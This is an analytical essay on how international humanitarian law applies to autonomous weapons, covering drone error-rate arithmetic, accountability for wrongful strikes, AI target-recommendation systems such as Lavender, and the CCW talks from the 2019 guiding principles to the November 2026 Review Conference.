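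Suppose a captain wants to keep armed drones over a road junction to stop enemy tanks, replacing each drone that strikes. All the figures here are invented. Twenty civilian vehicles cross the area every hour, and each has a 1% chance of being wrongfully attacked by a drone.

The expected number of wrongful attacks is the number of vehicles per hour, times the number of hours, times the chance of wrongly attacking each vehicle. That is 20 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.2 for one hour and 1.2 for six. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 18% in one hour and 70% in six. The risk rises because the captain has exposed more people to the same error rate.

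IHL does not set an acceptable number of expected errors. If the captain decides that anything above 0.1 is too much for the advantage expected, the formula gives a limit of thirty minutes. If only two vehicles an hour use the road at night, six hours of darkness bring 0.12 expected errors, fewer than one hour of daytime traffic. Moving the window to the night may therefore protect civilians more than shortening it, and the captain loses nothing by doing so if the tanks also move at night.

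Limiting the number of strikes can prevent repeated mistakes, but it does not make the first strike more likely to hit a tank. Suppose the captain allows a single strike, and one tank is likely to pass in six hours, a rate of about 0.17 an hour. Wrongful attacks occur at a rate of 0.2 an hour, so even if the drone hits every tank it sees, the first strike is slightly more likely to land on a civilian vehicle.

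The traffic figure also goes out of date. If people start to leave a nearby town in the third hour and 200 vehicles cross the junction, the expected number of errors in that hour alone is two. If conditions stay the same, six one-hour launches carry the same expected harm as one six-hour launch, but the shorter launches give the captain five chances to notice a change.

Lawyers can disagree about whether mistaken attacks of this kind belong in the proportionality calculation, which covers incidental harm from attacks on lawful targets. The rule on precautions applies either way. A captain who could easily have achieved the same result with a shorter or later window would struggle to explain why they chose a six-hour window during daytime traffic.

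### Who answers for a bad strike

Principle (d) requires accountability "in accordance with applicable international law", which contains three separate kinds of responsibility.

| Kind | Who answers | What has to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state, which must stop the breach and make reparation | A breach of international law by its forces; no individual need be guilty |
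| Individual criminal liability | The person who planned, ordered or carried out the attack | A war crime, with the required state of mind, usually intent or knowledge |
| Command responsibility | A superior with effective control over the offenders | Subordinates' crimes that the superior knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish |

Suppose a drone destroys a farm lorry and kills the four people in it. If a captain set the drone to attack every vehicle on a road the captain knew was full of refugees, the captain committed a war crime and the state is also responsible. A colonel who knew the captain did this regularly and let it continue is liable as a commander.

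If the captain instead meant to attack only tanks but relied on a week-old traffic report when a fresh one was available, the state has probably breached the rule on precautions. The captain may face military discipline, but a war crimes conviction is unlikely, because ordinary carelessness usually falls short of the required state of mind. If everyone checked what they could and the drone still misidentified the lorry as a tank, there may be no breach, and international law may hold neither the state nor anyone in its army liable for the four deaths.

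### Is there an accountability gap?

In its 2019 statement, Human Rights Watch made two arguments that people often treat as one. It argued that fully autonomous weapons lack the human judgement needed to weigh civilian harm against military advantage in changing and unforeseen situations. It also argued that these weapons would leave a gap in individual criminal responsibility, because holding commanders liable for a machine's unforeseeable actions outside their control would be legally difficult and unfair.

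The usual reply to the argument about proportionality is that the rule binds the commander, which is the point behind principle (i). Moyes, though a critic of autonomous weapons, agrees in the commentary by the organisation Article 36. He adds that people can always comply with the law, because they can decide not to launch an attack, or can suspend it or change its parameters.

This reply is correct, but it also restricts the states that rely on it. If only the commander's judgement counts, the attack must end once the information behind that judgement is out of date. Where a situation changes unpredictably within minutes, a commander cannot lawfully launch a weapon for hours and leave later decisions to its software. Human Rights Watch's point therefore still holds as a limit on how such weapons may be used.

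Human Rights Watch compared the weapon to a subordinate whose crimes a commander should have prevented. The comparison fails because command responsibility requires a subordinate's crime, and a machine cannot commit one. The captain who launched the drone is still directly responsible for that decision, as with any other weapon. Calling a wrongful attack "unforeseeable" can also mislead. In the junction example, nobody could have known which vehicle the drones would hit, but a captain who had the figures knew that six hours would more likely than not bring a wrongful attack.

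The remaining case is an honest mistake for which nobody is criminally liable. Criminal law leaves this gap on purpose, and the same gap exists for bombs and rifles. Autonomy makes it more troubling if armies come to make many more such mistakes, or if they buy systems so opaque that every error looks like an honest one.

Moyes worries that a commander may be formally accountable, as the person in the chain of command, without being reasonably responsible for the result, because the institution authorised the weapon to operate with too much freedom. Suppose the ministry sets six hours as the standard flight time, the manufacturer supplies no error rate for farm vehicles, and the captain has ten minutes to approve the launch. The captain's name is on the order, but others made the decisions that led to the deaths of the people in the lorry. Moyes fears that armies will gradually get used to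 this, until responsibility is spread among so many people that it "never really" rests with anyone.

Principle (d) does not address his point, since this captain already has a chain of command. The sentence in (b) about the weapon's entire life cycle is more useful, although Moyes thinks it adds little without elaboration. A state can elaborate it by recording who set each limit, on what evidence, and whether the person launching the weapon had the authority and time to tighten it. Investigators could then trace the six-hour setting to the official who chose it. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) argues that accountability is only possible with meaningful human control, and counts users' functional understanding of the system as a key part of that control. The captain's case supports this, because even records that show who made a poor decision cannot give the captain information that nobody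 collected.

### Software that recommends targets

Many armies now use software that proposes targets for a person to approve. Ukraine trains targeting models on battlefield data in its Delta command system, and Israel has used systems called Habsora, Lavender and Where's Daddy in Gaza, according to cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*. *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (Sari and Evans, 2026) discusses the United Kingdom's plan for a Digital Targeting Web to speed up targeting decisions.

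Software that can only make recommendations falls outside paragraph 25 of the 2026 elements, because it cannot engage a target without an operator. An earlier draft also covered weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation". *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), by the organisation Article 36, supported this as a safeguard against loopholes, but the sentence had been removed by December 2025.

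Whether paragraph 25 covers a system depends on what the system can do, so a state cannot always avoid the paragraph by adding an approval button. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, which tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them. Paragraph 25 does not cover a gun of this type if it cannot fire until a marine approves, but it does if the gun also has a mode in which it fires by itself, even if the unit never uses that mode. The paragraph also covers recommendation software connected to drones that could strike without waiting for approval.

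Principle (b) goes further than paragraph 25 because it covers human responsibility for "decisions on the use of weapons systems", and approving a recommended target is such a decision, whatever produced the recommendation. IHL also requires the person who approves the target to do everything feasible to verify it. Principle (c) is less certain to apply, because a state can argue that a list of names on a screen is not a weapon.

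The reports about Lavender show how cursory human approval can be. According to the Lieber Institute, the system generated tens of thousands of potential human targets early in the Gaza war, and operators often spent about twenty seconds on each, with a reported error rate of 10%. These details come from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to journalists. The Israeli military has described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and says analysts must examine each target independently.

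If the reported figures are right, an operator working without a break would process 180 targets an hour, and 18 of them would be wrong. To cut the error rate among approved targets to 1%, the operator would have to catch about nine in ten of the wrong ones without rejecting any correct ones. Anyone seems unlikely to manage that in twenty seconds per target, especially given automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own doubts.

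A state that relies on human approval can measure whether that approval has any effect. It can log how long each decision takes and how often operators reject a recommendation, and make sure that they see the underlying intelligence as well as the score. During exercises, it can add known civilians to the queue of proposed targets and count how many the operators approve. If they approve nearly all of them, they are hardly making the decision for the purposes of principle (b), even though they are in the chain of command.

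## Are the principles enough? Critics, defenders and the talks since 2019

A defence ministry can use the eleven principles as a reason to review its weapons thoroughly, limit their flights and test its operators, but it can also affirm all eleven without doing any of this. Critics conclude that states need new binding rules. Defenders reply that IHL already contains binding rules and that states should apply them better. The talks from 2020 to November 2026 provide some evidence on both positions.

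### Guidance in place of a treaty

In June 2019, two months before the Group settled the final text, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) told an informal consultation in Geneva that it did not want more principles. The Campaign, then a coalition of 112 organisations, asked what it means to "operationalize" guiding principles, and why states would discuss best practices for weapons that, by the CCW's own account, did not yet exist. It wanted states to negotiate a new CCW protocol, and feared that governments would use weaker measures to justify further investment in the weapons.

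States can "operationalize" some of the principles. They can put (e) into practice by giving their reviewers the power to reject a weapon, and (c) by writing limits on area and duration into orders. Principles (j) and (k) give a ministry nothing to implement. Progress has been slow even on the practical ones. In September 2026 India suggested that the Group's next mandate should let states discuss how they implement the principles at home, according to a United Nations transcript. This probably means that states had not been comparing their practice regularly since 2019.

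The fear about investment has less support. Armies in Ukraine and Gaza adopted new targeting software under the pressure of war, and the principles probably made little difference to what they bought.

### Applying the law and adding to it

Principle (a) rebuts a claim that no state had made. In the commentary by the organisation Article 36, Moyes worries that such statements become a "comfortable mantra" that lets delegations avoid harder subjects.

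States and organisations that agree on principle (a) draw opposite conclusions from it. Russia sees no need for further restrictions, while the ICRC wants additional rules.

Even where a general rule applies, a more specific one may still be useful. For example, a driver's general duty to take care applies fully outside a school, yet most countries also set a speed limit there. Drivers disagree about what counts as careful, and police can measure speed more easily than carelessness.

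At the preparatory meeting of September 2026, Russia also wanted to let states choose their own forms of human control. This makes some sense because weapons and settings differ, and a detailed rule could soon be out of date. Austria answered at the same meeting that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. A treaty could address both points by setting a few limits for everyone and leaving the rest to each state. Switzerland came close to this position when it said it was open to combining legally and politically binding elements.

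Moyes's complaint that (a) leaves out human rights law matters even though the CCW deals with armed conflict, because autonomous weapons could also be used in peacetime. If a border force installed a gun that fires at anyone who climbs a fence, IHL would not apply, so (a) would not restrict the gun. Human rights law would almost certainly forbid it, because that law allows such force only when absolutely necessary. The ICRC expects that weapons built to target people on the battlefield would spread to policing.

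### A ban on weapons that target people

The ICRC's most important proposal is a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that people trigger by their "presence, proximity or contact", a phrase also used in the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The ban would also cover weapons whose target profile, the pattern of sensor data they treat as a target, represents a person. An autonomous weapon that targets tanks would remain lawful, even though tanks have people inside.

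The ICRC's main reason is that a person's legal status can change in a second. Once a soldier is wounded or raises their hands, attacking them is illegal, but software that recognises uniforms and rifles may miss the change. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations. It also says experience with other weapons suggests that governments and armed groups would acquire, modify and misuse these.

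A defender of existing law can answer that attacking a surrendering soldier is already a crime, and that where people are likely to surrender, a commander may not launch a weapon that cannot recognise it. On this view, a ban adds nothing where the law already prohibits an attack, and it forbids a few acceptable uses, such as a gun that guards a sealed minefield. It would also rule out future software that recognises raised hands more reliably than a frightened young soldier does.

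The ICRC's claim is about risk, so it does not prove that every such weapon is unlawful. The better argument for the ban is that outsiders could more easily check compliance. An inspector who examines a captured drone may be able to tell whether its target list includes people, but cannot tell from the drone whether a commander sensibly judged the chance of surrender.

No such ban made it into the Group's text. The chair's 2025 drafts contained a related limit, restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, but it was gone by July 2026. On 3 December 2026 the ICRC renewed its call for the ban in the Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026).

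### Whether autonomy spares civilians

Principle (h), on using the technology to uphold compliance with IHL, goes back to a 2018 US working paper on "humanitarian benefits". The paper's examples include munitions that disarm themselves and systems that reduce the need to fire immediately in self-defence. A soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a fast-approaching car because waiting could be fatal. If a machine is at the barrier instead, the unit can wait to see whether the driver brakes. Russia also told the September 2026 meeting that it saw big advantages in these weapons from the standpoint of IHL.

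Moyes accepts that new technology may reduce the risk to civilians compared with established weapons. He objects that principle (h) omits this comparison and so presents weapons as a means of protecting civilians. He also notes that the states promoting (h) do not admit any problem with compliance today, which makes it unclear what the technology would improve.

However, the law tolerates some civilian harm in attacks on lawful targets, so a more precise weapon can save lives even in an army that already obeys every rule. The benefit is then fewer deaths rather than better compliance, and stating this would have made principle (h) clearer.

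The comparison also has to include how often an army uses the weapon. Suppose a drone strike harms half as many civilians as the artillery strike it replaces. If drones are so cheap that the army carries out three times as many strikes, total harm rises by 50%. A government that cites (h) in favour of a weapon should name the weapon it replaces and estimate both the harm per strike and the number of strikes.

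### A forum that includes the major military powers

Moyes points out that the drafters of principle (k) called the CCW an appropriate framework rather than the appropriate forum, and he reads the CCW's endorsement of itself as a sign of insecurity. He questions whether a body that works by consensus can produce a meaningful result.

India and Japan both argued in September 2026 that the talks should stay in the CCW because the states most likely to build these weapons take part in it. South Africa wanted a clear mandate to negotiate, but it also warned against moving the talks elsewhere because parallel processes could deepen divisions.

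The campaigners had warned in 2019 that willing states would take another path if the CCW did not act. A group of governments had done so after CCW talks in 1996 produced only restrictions on anti-personnel mines, negotiating a complete ban outside the convention. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia, China and India did not, and five of Russia's European neighbours left after its invasion of Ukraine. The Arms Trade Treaty is a more encouraging precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in 2013, but the UN General Assembly adopted it by vote a few days later. China joined in 2020, although Russia has not joined and the United States never ratified it.

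A treaty without the major powers would not directly restrain the armies with the most advanced autonomous weapons, though it can still bind its members and put pressure on others. Principle (k) is therefore better than Moyes allows, provided that the CCW eventually produces results.

### From the failure of 2021 to the 2026 elements

The pandemic reduced the Group's work in 2020 to one session. In December 2021 many states went to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference hoping for a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Russia, India and the United States were among the states that opposed this, and the parties agreed only that the Group should keep discussing "possible measures" in 2022.

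In 2023 the parties asked the Group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) traces how support has grown since then. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the chair's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later there were more than 70, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them, just over half of the 128.

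A majority is not enough where decisions require consensus, but Panama raised Article 8 of the convention as an option. It allows a majority of the parties to have a conference convened to consider a new protocol, though the conference would probably still need consensus to adopt one.

The Group adopted the elements on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. On EJIL: Talk!, Sari calls the report "a significant diplomatic breakthrough" but says it leaves key questions open.

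The elements contain prohibitions, as France emphasised after the adoption. These were in paragraphs 31 to 34 of the July draft. The ICRC singled out the prohibition on effects that people cannot anticipate and limit, and said it puts the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. It makes the old rule easier to apply to software, but adds no new restriction for a state that already obeyed that rule.

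Austria complained that the Group had deleted important paragraphs and that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. It did not name them. France listed four subjects that still needed work:

- legal reviews of modified weapons;
- limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters;
- the technical side of testing and evaluation;
- accountability in practice.

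The United States also mentioned reviews of modified weapons, but said the Group had simply needed more time. Austria's account seems more accurate on this point, because the United States had rejected the subparagraph the day before the adoption.

Türkiye also made a statement about the elements as a whole before the adoption, recorded in another United Nations transcript. It joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements do not create new legal obligations, and that "must" in the text only reflects duties a state already has. It added that the Group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Türkiye is right that the elements create no new legal obligations, and this applies to every state, because the Group recommended them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", the same formula that precedes the 2019 principles.

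### What became of the eleven principles

The elements do not replace the principles. India described them as building on the eleven principles and making them concrete, which is accurate for about half of the list. The comparison below relies mainly on the chair's presentation of the adopted text and delegations' comments on it.

| 2019 principle | Treatment in the 2026 elements | Result |
|---|---|---|
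| (a) IHL applies | Affirmed, with related prohibitions | More specific |
| (b), (d) Responsibility and accountability | Measures on both | Kept, with little on accountability in practice |
| (c) Human-machine interaction | Paragraph 36 requires control and human judgement and specifies how people exercise them | Stricter |
| (e) Legal review | Paragraph 37 | Kept, without an agreed rule on modified weapons |
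| (f) Security and proliferation | Risk measures; Armenia missed transfer and diversion in the draft of 3 September | Possibly weaker on proliferation |
| (g) Risk assessment | A "broad range" of measures across the life cycle; people must be able to understand the weapon's use and effects | Stricter |
| (h), (i), (j) Benefits, anthropomorphism, peaceful uses | Not among the subjects the chair listed | Apparently dropped, but still part of the 2019 text |
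| (k) The CCW as framework | The characterisation applies within the CCW | Kept in practice |

The new text may offer less than the old one in two respects. The introduction to the 2019 principles mentions "relevant ethical perspectives", while Panama regretted that the elements left out ethical considerations. Principle (c) refers to "applicable international law" in general, whereas human control must now ensure compliance with international law "applicable in armed conflict", in the chair's words, so the text still does not cover the border gun in peacetime.

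The stricter wording on control and risk is evidence that the principles alone were not enough. Even the United States, one of the principles' defenders, praised the new paragraphs on control as "critical advances" and asked for further work on how existing rules apply. This does not show that states need new law, since more detailed guidance could in theory fill the same gaps.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

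The Group left it to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference to decide what to do with the elements. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That is more than four in five UN members. Assembly resolutions pass by majority and do not bind states, so the vote showed how widespread the concern was but left every state's veto in the CCW in place.

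The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted states that were only open to a binding protocol as well as those actively supporting one. The United States proposed five years of work towards a non-binding text. Russia objected to a mandate to negotiate. On 18 November the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned that states had to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

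The talks ran past their deadline into the early hours of Saturday, 21 November. The conference president, Julien Thoni, told reporters that the parties had agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). They did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding, which CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel. The parties scheduled meetings for March and August 2027.

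Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Human Rights Watch called it "disappointing". Their frustration is understandable. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. States have now given themselves until 2028 to produce a text, which may not be a treaty.

The word "elaborate" is probably less of a defeat than it looks. In 2019 the General Assembly accepted a Russian proposal to set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. More importantly, that committee had a mandate for a convention, while the CCW parties have one for an "instrument". An "instrument" still goes further than the "possible measures" of 2021, though any party can block the result. The United States also accepted two years instead of five without getting a promise that the text would be non-binding.
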